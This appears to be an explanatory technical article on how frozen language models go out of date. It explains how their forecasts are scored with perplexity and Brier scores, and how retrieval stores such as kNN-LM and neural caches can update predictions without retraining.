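# Keeping a language model's predictions about future events current without retraining

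## What a frozen model predicts, and how its predictions are scored

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that predicts text. People use these models to answer questions, write code and sometimes estimate how likely a future event is. Developers train a model on an enormous body of writing, and its knowledge of the world stops when training ends. Training it again brings it up to date but is very expensive. A cheaper option is to leave the model unchanged and give it recent documents when someone wants a prediction. Whether this works depends on how the model makes predictions, and checking whether it works requires a way to score them.

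### From a context to a probability

Given some text, called the context, a language model returns a probability for each word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English the difference seldom matters.) In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the context is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "wasn't" almost zero. To generate text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The model answers questions in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model trained on enough questions with their answers gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin"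 a high probability.

These probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold grammar, the habits of different kinds of writing and a vast number of facts, including who held which office when the texts were written. The context is the text available to the model when it makes a prediction, including instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents someone has added. The context window of a current model can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens.

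A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes while it is in use. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes only the context and the intermediate values of the calculation, and whatever the model picked up from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends. Developers can change the weights only by training the model further. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models further on web text from after the end of their original training. Five of the six then did better on questions about later news, and the average gain across all six was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. On true-or-false questions about later news, the model that gained most went from wrong to right on 25% of the questions, but from right to wrong on 13%.

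A frozen model can use information that was not in its training text as soon as that information is in its context window. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on news up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019, which contained words that were absent or rare in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent. The first time such a word appeared in an article, the model typically gave it a probability of about 1 in 695. The second time, the probability was about 1 in 76 if the first occurrence was still in the context window, and less than 1 in 2,700 if it was not.

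### Asking for the probability of an event

A forecasting question is about an event that has not yet been decided, and it has a fixed date and a rule for settling the answer. Researchers can get a probability from a model in two ways. The first is to use its next-word probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the model must reply "Yes" or "No", and the researchers rescale the probabilities of those two words so that they add up to 1. If "Yes" has 0.48 and "No" has 0.32, the forecast probability of "Yes" is 0.48 divided by 0.80, or 0.6. The second way is to tell the model to write down a number. The same paper uses this method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), the written number was the more stable measure.

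A written "0.7" is still a string of tokens that is probable under the model in its context. The procedure doesn't guarantee that events given this forecast happen seven times in ten.

One prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tells the model to always give a number between 0 and 1, falling back on the base rate (how often events of that sort happen) if necessary. It also tells the model to "recall relevant recent events", but a frozen model working from its weights alone can only recall events from before the end of training. The prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds summaries of news articles to the question, which can give a model newer information without changing its weights.

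### Later words and later events

"Predicting the future" can mean predicting the wording of texts that people have yet to write, or predicting the outcomes of events that have yet to happen. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* defines the first as a task in which a model uses a dated history of documents to assign probabilities to future documents. Forecasting questions are about outcomes. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained on English text from before 1931 and present an early test of its ability to predict the future. The test measures how improbable the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events was, according to the probabilities the model assigned. The improbability rose for events after 1930, but this result doesn't show what probability the model would have given to the outbreak of a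 second world war by 1940.

Evidence about keeping models current comes from both kinds of prediction, and each has its own score.

The usual score for wording is perplexity. Take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came, multiply these probabilities together, take the Nth root, where N is the number of words, and invert the result:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

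If a model continues "so long and thanks for" with "all the", and the two words have probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, their product is 0.339 and its square root is 0.582. The perplexity is the inverse of that root, 1.72. If the continuation is "all of", and "of" has a probability of only 0.02, the perplexity is 10.7. Lower is better. The teaching notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explain perplexity as a branching factor, roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that gave every word in its vocabulary the same probability would score the size of the vocabulary.

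For events, the commonest score is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not", averaged over all the questions. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores 0.09, and for one that does not, 0.49. Here too lower is better. The squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

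(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 0.5, lacks this property, so Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend using it only as a sanity check.

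Brier scores need a reference point, because the score a forecaster can get with no skill depends on how often the events happen. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, on which a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. When events happen 5% of the time, always saying 0.05 scores 0.0475. Scores on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues work through a mixed set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 rare events. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but has no skill on the coin flips averages 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better average, about 0.1. The scale can also differ between papers, since *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes,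 so that its scores run from 0 to 2 and an even guess between two outcomes scores 0.5. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model working alone scored 0.095 on 4,974 questions, against 0.076 for an outside forecast that the researchers had calibrated on earlier data.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with the question "Will he become Pope?" asked about each one. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does become Pope. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the others is badly calibrated, because one of the five front-runners,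 or 20%, becomes Pope. The second forecast is still more useful, and it has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

### Why a gain on words need not be a gain on events

An article's perplexity may change little when a model predicts the event better, because most of the words are predictable or unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the event. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 20 on a 500-word article about a new appointment. If better information raises the probability of the new minister's name, at its first mention, from 0.01 to 0.9, the perplexity falls only to about 19.8, even though the name is the news. Perplexity can also be low when the content is new. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) acknowledges that a paper with a breakthrough technique may not read as surprising text.

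Experiments also support this, though less directly. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) made 36 versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in blanked-out words, each with extra training on a million Reddit comments from a single month. For every month, the version trained on that month did best on its test comments, beating a version trained on all months together by about 1% on average. Proper nouns made up less than 5% of the test words but accounted for 37% of the gain. On a practical task, guessing which of five political forums a comment came from, month-specific training brought no clear benefit over training on the same sort of comments from all months, because the names the models had learned did not help to tell the forums apart.

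*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) worked on a much larger scale, with 114 monthly snapshots of the web. Its best continual training method predicted unseen web pages about as well as, or better than, periodic retraining from scratch, but scored slightly lower on a set of 22 general tasks (49.3 against 50.6). Neither study tested forecasts of events, but they show that perplexity can improve without a matching gain in usefulness, so a fall in perplexity may not mean better forecasting.

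### Three dates and a minister

Any claim that a model has predicted something depends on two dates. The first is the training cutoff, after which no text, or almost none, entered the training data. A developer's stated cutoff may cover only the main phase of training, while later phases bring in newer material, and Paleka and colleagues treat the model's release date as the only firm limit. The second is the as-of date, the date whose state of knowledge a forecast is supposed to reflect. For a live forecast, it is today. Researchers who cannot wait for events to unfold often set it in the past and ask about events whose outcomes they already know. They must then prevent leakage, which is when information from after the as-of date reaches the model.

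A time-split test trains a model on text from before some date and tests it on text or events from after that date. Lazaridou and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Perplexity varies from month to month for reasons unrelated to the age of the training text, such as document length, so they compared the model with a control trained on the same quantity of text with 2018 and 2019 included. The model trained only on older text had 6 to 16% higher perplexity than the control, depending on the collection of texts.

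Suppose a model has a training cutoff in January, and in June someone asks it whether a certain minister will still hold office on 31 December. The day of asking is the as-of date, and the government's official list on 31 December will settle the question. From its weights, the model can draw on the country's constitution, the minister's record up to January, and how long ministers there usually last. That may support a sensible probability, say 0.85. But its weights contain nothing from after January. In March a newspaper may have reported an inquiry into the minister's expenses. In May a coalition partner may have called for a resignation, and in June the prime minister may have promised a reshuffle before the autumn. The minister may even have resigned in April, two months before the question was asked.

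An episodic store is a collection of dated documents, kept outside the model's weights, that anyone can add to at any time. If it holds the articles from January to June, a search program can select the ones about this minister and this government, which is called retrieval, and place them in the context window. With the articles in view, the model might give a probability of 0.4 that the minister will still be in office in December. If the minister is gone by then, the Brier score for this question is 0.16, compared with 0.72 without the articles. If the minister survives, it is 0.36, compared with 0.02, so the forecast made without the articles scores better. Only an average over many questions can show whether forecasts made with the articles are better.

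In another experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, models answered questions about news articles from 2009 with the article in their context window. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored exactly as well as one trained on another year of text, because it could copy the answer out of the article. A model can likewise copy out who holds the office today if the right article is in the window. It cannot do this for the question about December, because nobody in June knows the answer. It has to judge how much an inquiry, a coalition partner's demand and a promised reshuffle should change its forecast.

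## Why a model trained on a fixed snapshot goes stale

In the minister example, the frozen model lacked only events from after its training cutoff. Missing events are the most obvious reason a model goes stale, but the language of the news also changes as new names appear and familiar words become more or less common. A model can also be out of date about the months just before its cutoff, because its training text usually contains little about them.

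### Measuring the effect of age

In their time-split test, Lazaridou and colleagues compared a model trained only on older text with a control, each with 287 million parameters (weights). They built the control's training set by starting with documents from the end of 2019 and working backwards until it was the same size as the older set, so it contained text from 2018 and 2019 in place of some of the oldest text. Both models predicted the same 24,000 unseen documents, 1,000 from each month of those two years.

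They did this for three collections: WMT, a public archive of news articles; CustomNews, a much larger set of English news that they compiled; and abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv.

| Collection | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of model with older text only | Increase | Share of control's training text from 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
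| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The increases depend on how much recent text the control received, so they are not a fixed rate of ageing. But the gap widened over the two test years on all three collections. The researchers found the same pattern in earlier test years, with training text that stopped as early as 2012, and in German news, where the gap was 15.2%.

A larger model did not go stale more slowly. The researchers trained a version with 448 million parameters, about 60% more, on the older text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller model's, but its gap to the control grew just as fast. By late 2019, the small control, trained on newer text, outperformed the larger model.

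### Facts that changed

An article from 2012 and one from 2019 may give different names for the holder of the same office, and a model trained only on the older one has no way to produce the newer name. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with 438 questions, such as who was prime minister of Canada on 8 June 2019, covering 22 kinds of office in 11 countries. They trained a series of models on news ending in each year from 2012 to 2019, taught each one the question format with questions about 2011, and then asked about 2019. The earlier a model's training text ended, the lower its accuracy, except that the model with text from 2019 did slightly worse than the one ending in 2018. The researchers attributed this to noise, and noticed that the 2019 model mixed up the Russian and American presidents, whose names often appeared together in that year's news.

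Their reading-comprehension test showed no such drop, because the model could copy the answer from the article in its context window. So the drop depends on whether the model has to answer from its weights.

Staleness can be hard to notice. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. That figure has been the European Union's limit since February 2024. The model answered from older American standards with higher thresholds, without indicating that the rules might have changed. A model's answers can also date from different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, whose training data ends in about 2023, on 18 recurring facts, each phrased in three ways. The models gave current answers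 alongside ones that were once correct but had become outdated, including some from before 2008.

### Names that did not exist

In CustomNews, about 27% of the distinct words in each month's articles had never occurred in the older training text. Lazaridou and colleagues defined *emerging new words* as words that appear at least 50 times in the test documents and are either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. On WMT this gave 287 words with 87,636 mentions, among them "Ardern", the name of the politician who became New Zealand's prime minister in late 2017. The model trained on the older text had a perplexity of 110 on these words and 22 on all words.

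That average covers the very different cases in the "Novichok" example. Perplexity is 695 at a word's first mention in an article. At the second mention, it is 76 if the first is still in the context window and 2,719 if it is not. The gap between 76 and 2,719 overstates the effect of the window. A second mention can fall outside the window only in a long article that uses the word sparingly, and a perplexity so much worse than 695 suggests that these cases were harder to begin with. The fall from 695 to 76 is still the main reason to expect an external store to help. If a search program puts a recent article about the prime minister of New Zealand in the window, the name is already there when the model first has to predict it.

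### Words whose frequency shifted

People also change how often they use centuries-old words and what they use them for. When Lazaridou and colleagues broke the WMT results down by part of speech, the performance of the model trained on older text declined fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It did badly on the names of people whose position in public life had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and on terms such as "MeToo", where the public debate had shifted. Performance on common nouns declined more slowly, but they are so numerous that they accounted for most of the overall decline. Performance also declined faster on text about politics and sport than on text about lifestyle.

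Some of the drift comes from the way developers gather text. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit collects at intervals. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines three large training collections made from it, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Year by year, the mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from that of 2013. The sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened the range of sites it visits. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the share of text that a detection program classed as machine-written also rose steeply.

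Tests go stale for the same reasons. The One Billion Word Benchmark, which researchers long used to compare language models by perplexity, was released in 2013 and consists of sentences from news published in 2011 or earlier. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained models of 128 million parameters on equal amounts of web text from 2013, 2016 and 2020. The later the training text, the worse the model did on the benchmark. Ranking models by this benchmark therefore penalises the more current ones. The experiment used only three models, and Common Crawl's coverage changed between 2016 and 2020, so we can't tell how much of the effect is due to changes in the world.

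### Thin coverage of the last months

A language model can be unreliable about the last year its training data covers. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 billion parameters on Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2024, shuffled together in the usual way. They tested it on facts that change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. Each question had four possible answers, and most of the wrong ones were correct for other years. The model's accuracy peaked for 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to the level of guessing for 2024.

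Fabre and colleagues suspect that models go stale because their training data repeats old text. Old pages stay online, and each new crawl collects many of them again. In the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used for further training, only 30 to 40% of the web addresses had not appeared in an earlier crawl. People also keep writing about an event for years. In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues found that a model could reach its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from a given month after training on crawls from years later, although part of that delay may come from Common Crawl collecting Wikipedia pages late.

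The order of training matters too. When Fabre and colleagues trained a model on the snapshots in date order, from 2018 to 2025, its accuracy was highest on the most recent years. Even then, its knowledge varied with the subject's popularity. On questions about 2024 that it had to answer in its own words, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half.

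*TiEBe* (2025) found a different pattern, perhaps because it tested models on notable world events. The models' accuracy was roughly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, in line with their cutoffs. A famous event generates a great deal of text within weeks, while a minor story, such as one about a junior minister's expenses, does not. For a forecast about that minister, the months just before the cutoff matter most, but the weights are likely to cover them worst. A document store meant to keep the model current should therefore include documents from well before the cutoff as well as after it.

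### Stated and effective cutoffs

A single cutoff date can't describe coverage that fades gradually and differs between subjects. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date at which a source, such as Wikipedia, best matches what a model learned. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, measured a model's perplexity on each month's versions, and took the month with the lowest perplexity.

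For models trained on the Pile, an open collection that gives triple weight to a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the lowest point was also March 2020. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model's lowest point was in the middle of 2019. The researchers found that over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that data were versions from before 2023. These older versions came from web crawls, and the programs that remove duplicates missed many of them because the copies differed slightly.

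This method needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, selected by hand so that nobody could have answered them reliably before the event. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to find dates at which the average score dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff of July 2024. For Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, it fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024.

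Refusals make such dates less certain, because a model may decline to answer even when its weights hold the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions between its two drops. Asking a model for its cutoff is no more reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, but the date its developer gave and the date the test found were both about a year later.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) made the most recent measurements in *FinCutBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, then looked for the first month in which a model's accuracy had fallen to its later, low level. They redrew the sample of questions 1,000 times to see how much that month depended on the choice of questions, and reported the range containing the middle 90% of the results.

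| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

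The two GPT models scored above the low level they later fell to on questions about events weeks or months after their stated cutoffs. This is consistent with the warning by Paleka and colleagues that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past the date its developer gives. That later knowledge is a source of leakage in backtests.

A model can also have training data from months about which it can answer almost nothing. Anthropic describes Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge as reliable up to February 2025, and the model's training data runs to July 2025. Its accuracy was 37% for January 2025 and 27% for February, when guessing would give 25%. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell more gradually, starting in October 2025 and reaching a similarly low level eight months later. These dates apply to financial facts, and the same model might have a different effective cutoff for politics.

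### Updating the weights instead

The main alternative to a store is to keep training the model as new text arrives. Lazaridou and colleagues tried a light form of this called *dynamic evaluation*. The model goes through the test documents in order of publication. It predicts each one, and then the program changes the weights slightly so that the text it has just seen becomes more probable:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(Dₜ; θₜ)

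Here θₜ denotes the model's weights when document Dₜ arrives, and L is the model's loss on that document, the sum of the negative log probabilities it gave to the actual words. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each update moves the weights the opposite way, and α sets the size of the step. In practice, the researchers took several steps per document and split long documents into blocks.

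The gains were largest where the model was most out of date. On WMT, perplexity on emerging new words fell from 110 to 66, and on their first mention it fell from 695 to 357. On all words it fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. On arXiv abstracts the updated model reached 20.98, overtaking the control after only about a week's worth of abstracts. On CustomNews it reached 20.72, still much worse than the control's 18.38. On both news collections the gap to the control kept growing, though more slowly. Updating only the model's 198,000 bias terms (constants that it adds at various points in its calculations) worked about as well on WMT as updating all 287 million parameters.

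However, the updated model did worse than the frozen one on text from the original training period (2007 to 2017 for WMT), and the gap was larger for older text. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because the same weights hold old and new information, so changing them for one can damage the other.

Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *TiC-LM*, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on each new monthly crawl alone had about 8.5% higher perplexity on older pages than a model trained on all the months together. When half of each month's training text came from earlier crawls, the difference shrank to 0.7%. Öncel and colleagues did not deliberately add old text, but their crawls contained many old pages, and five of their six models improved even on questions about news from before the cutoff. Even the model that gained most went from right to wrong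 on 9% of the true-or-false questions about earlier news, while it went from wrong to right on 26%.

Adding an article to a store changes no weights, so it can't cause this kind of forgetting. Lazaridou and colleagues suggested external memories as a way forward, citing systems such as kNN-LM, which looks up similar passages each time it predicts a word. Their results also suggest that a model adapts faster through its context window than through dynamic evaluation. Dynamic evaluation roughly halved the perplexity of a new name at its first mention, while an earlier mention in the window was associated with a ninefold reduction and required no training.

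### From 287 million parameters to current models

The model Lazaridou and colleagues used had less than a thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. They also tested a larger version, but it had only 1.6 times as many parameters, so comparing the two gives little evidence on its own about whether larger models go stale more slowly.

Thomas and colleagues later trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of their three collections and tested every model on every year. They measured excess loss, which is a model's loss on a given year minus the loss of the model trained on that year's text. Excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the training and test years, and it was larger when the training year came first. Predicting forwards in time is therefore harder than predicting backwards, and users of a frozen model always need it to predict forwards.

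In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At both sizes, a model trained month by month had about 17% higher perplexity on later, unseen months than an equally large model trained on all of them. On news sites the gaps were 11% and 12%. Fabre and colleagues tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that, within a family, larger models scored higher on every year but declined in the same way on recent years. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) had reported similar trends across model sizes on practical language tasks.

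For the largest models, the evidence comes from questions about facts. *FinCutBench* also asked models for companies' quarterly earnings per share, counting an answer as correct if it was within 10% or five cents of the true figure, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 87% of results published before its accuracy began to decline and 31% of those published after the decline leveled off. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 21% to 14%. The larger model's accuracy started higher and fell further, so scale may make the drop at the cutoff steeper.

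The finding that weights go out of date even in larger models therefore holds well beyond the original experiment. The exact percentages do not carry over because they depend on the collection and on how much recent text the control received. The figure of 2,719 comes from a model with a context window of a couple of thousand tokens. Current windows are far longer, so the first mention of a new name almost never drops out before the article ends.

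## Memories that change the next-word probabilities

The external memories that Lazaridou and colleagues pointed to, such as kNN-LM, are the oldest form of episodic store. They hold a very large number of fragments, each a context and the single word that followed it, and use these to change the probability of the next word directly instead of giving the model articles to read. A program searches by context, called the key, and gets back the word, called the value.

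### How kNN-LM works

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added a store of contexts to an already trained language model with 247 million weights. They called the result kNN-LM, where "kNN" stands for "k nearest neighbours", the k stored contexts most similar to the current one.

The method relies on the vector, a long list of numbers, that a model already calculates from each context and uses to work out the next-word probabilities. Contexts that call for similar next words tend to get similar vectors. An English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should be followed by much the same words, even without knowing what Dickens wrote. Khandelwal and colleagues suspected that models, too, are better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting the next word.

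To build the store, they ran the model once over a collection of text. For each word wᵢ in the collection, they saved the vector of the context before it, f(cᵢ), as the key and the word itself as the value:

(kᵢ, vᵢ) = (f(cᵢ), wᵢ)

The vector has 1,024 numbers and comes from the model's last layer. This step doesn't change the model's weights and takes a fraction of the computation needed for one round of training on the same text.

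To predict the word after a new context x, the program calculates f(x) and finds the 1,024 stored keys closest to it. It measures closeness by the squared distance d between two vectors. Each neighbour then votes for the word stored with it, and closer neighbours count for more:

p_kNN(y | x) = [sum of exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))) over neighbours with vᵢ = y] ÷ [sum of exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))) over all neighbours]

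Finally, the program mixes this with the model's own probability, p_LM, using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

In one of the paper's examples, the context describes a singer's operatic debut as Micaela in 1909 and ends with "Bizet's". The next word is "Carmen", which the model alone gave a probability of 0.167. The closest stored context, about the composer Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, "including Bizet's", was also followed by "Carmen". All the retrieved contexts together gave the word a probability of 0.624.

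### A new name, step by step

Suppose a country appoints a finance minister called Varga after the model's training cutoff, and someone adds recent news to the store. The model is predicting the next word of an article that begins "Reporters questioned the new finance minister,". Its weights hold almost nothing about Varga, so it gives the name a probability of 0.001. In this example, the program retrieves four neighbours instead of 1,024 to keep the arithmetic short.

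| Stored context | Next word | Distance | exp(−distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The premier chose as finance minister" | Varga | 2.0 | 0.135 |
| "a farewell dinner for the finance minister," | Lund | 2.5 | 0.082 |
| "opening the debate, finance minister" | Varga | 3.0 | 0.050 |
| "a spokesman for the finance minister" | said | 3.2 | 0.041 |

The last column adds up to 0.308, and the two rows for Varga to 0.185, so the memory gives "Varga" a probability of 0.6. With λ at 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.001, or about 0.151. The surprise of a word, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by its probability. Here it falls from 10.0 bits to 2.7. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise per word.)

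The memory also gives about 0.27 to Lund, the previous minister. The formula compares contexts and ignores dates, so an article from five years ago counts as much as one from this morning if its wording is equally close. In a store that covers many years of news, former office-holders can easily receive more probability than the current one.

λ limits how much the neighbours can help or harm a prediction. At 0.25, a name that the model gives almost no probability can't rise much above 0.25, even if every neighbour has it as the next word. A word that none of the neighbours has keeps three quarters of its probability, which adds only 0.4 bits of surprise. At 0.9, "Varga" would rise to 0.54, but a word missing from the neighbours would keep only a tenth of its probability, adding 3.3 bits.

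### From recent words to recent news

The idea is older than neural language models. In 1988, Kuhn proposed a cache model for speech recognition, which raises the probability of recently used words because a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on the Wikipedia page about tigers but 0.0037% of the words in Wikipedia as a whole.

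Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, adapted this for neural networks. Their neural cache saves the vector at each recent position along with the word that followed. It then weights each saved word by how well its vector matches the current one:

p_cache(w) ∝ sum of exp(θ hₜ·hᵢ) over saved positions i followed by w

Here hₜ is the current vector, hᵢ is a saved one, and θ sets how much the match between them counts. If θ is 0, every saved position counts equally and the method reduces to Kuhn's. The neural cache needs no training, and it can predict a word missing from the model's vocabulary once the word has occurred. On WikiText-103, a standard benchmark of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words of training text, a cache of 2,000 words cut perplexity from 48.7 to 40.8.

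A cache of 2,000 words covers the last few pages at most. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, instead stored every word the model had read and used a fast approximate search to find the 1,024 nearest entries. In their main test, which resembles a frozen model reading the news, they trained a model on news from 2007 and tested it on news from each year up to 2011, adding the test text to the store as they went.

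The store lowered the frozen model's perplexity on 2011 news from 268.8 to 214.3. A cache of recent words alone lowered it only to 265.2, because the sentences in the collection were in random order, so each one was unrelated to those before it.

The store did not slow the model's ageing, though. On news from 2007, the year of the training text, it lowered perplexity from 220.9 to 166.5, a slightly larger percentage drop than on news from 2011. Perplexity was about 48 points higher for 2011 than for 2007 both with and without the store. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from access to more examples of news writing, which the model lacked after training on only 2 million words. The random order also means that the model could use a sentence from December to predict one from January, which would be impossible in real forecasting.

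### Swapping the store

Khandelwal and colleagues first filled their store with the model's own training text, so it contained nothing new. Perplexity on WikiText-103 still fell from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding a neural cache of words from earlier in the same article lowered it to 15.79, a record at the time.

kNN-LM's improvement over the original model suggests that the weights had not kept everything in the training text that was useful for prediction. The researchers also trained a model to memorise the text until it reached zero error on it. Mixing that model's predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for kNN-LM on the same validation text.

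For keeping a model current, the more important case is a store that holds text the model was not trained on. Three experiments compare storing new text with training the model on it.

| Model's training text | Text in the store | Test text | Model alone | With store | Trained on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words of Wikipedia | 3 billion words of Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 | 15.17 |
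| 3 billion words of Wikipedia | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 | 11.89 |
| News | 19 million words of legal text | Legal text | 106.56 | 12.64 | 8.61 |

The numbers are perplexities. The first two rows come from Khandelwal and colleagues, and the third comes from *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021). In the last column, the Wikipedia and book models were trained only on the new text, while the legal model is the news model after further training.

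Changing the store adapted a model to a new field within hours, without altering its weights. Training gave better results in two of the three cases; the exception was the case where the new text was the same kind as the old but 30 times larger. None of these tests split the text by date. News from next month is closer in style to the model's training text than legal text is, so changing the store should help less with news.

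### How much to trust the memory

The best value of λ was 0.25 for the Wikipedia model with its own training text in the store, 0.65 for the Wikipedia model reading books, and 0.9 for the news model reading legal text. The less a model's training covered the material, the more weight the memory should get. A single λ is a compromise for a news article, because the model can already predict most of the words well but may never have been trained on the names. He et al. found that on WikiText-103 the mixing made 61% of words less probable, even though perplexity improved overall.

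A λ chosen for one month can also be wrong for the next. In *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021), Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong trained models on news from January to October, chose settings such as λ using November's news, and tested on December's. The store held only the training articles.

| Model | Perplexity, November | Perplexity, December |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL (no store) | 15.6 | 15.5 |
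| kNN-LM | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Adaptive semiparametric model | 13.0 | 14.0 |

kNN-LM had an advantage of 2.5 points in November and 0.3 in December. The researchers attributed this to λ, which they had tuned on November. Another possible cause is that a store ending in October had less to offer on December's stories.

Their own model replaces λ with a gate, which it calculates afresh for every word. The program retrieves four neighbours, combines the vectors of their words into one vector mₜ, and blends this with the model's own vector hₜ:

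zₜ = (1 − gₜ) ⊙ mₜ + gₜ ⊙ hₜ, where gₜ = σ(w_g hₜ)

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and w_g is a vector of weights learned in training. The model relies on the context it is reading when the gate is near 1, and on the store when it is near 0. The gated model used the same four neighbours as the kNN-LM in the test and still kept 1.5 points of its advantage in December. Fixed mixing therefore probably caused much of the loss, though the gated model's advantage shrank as well.

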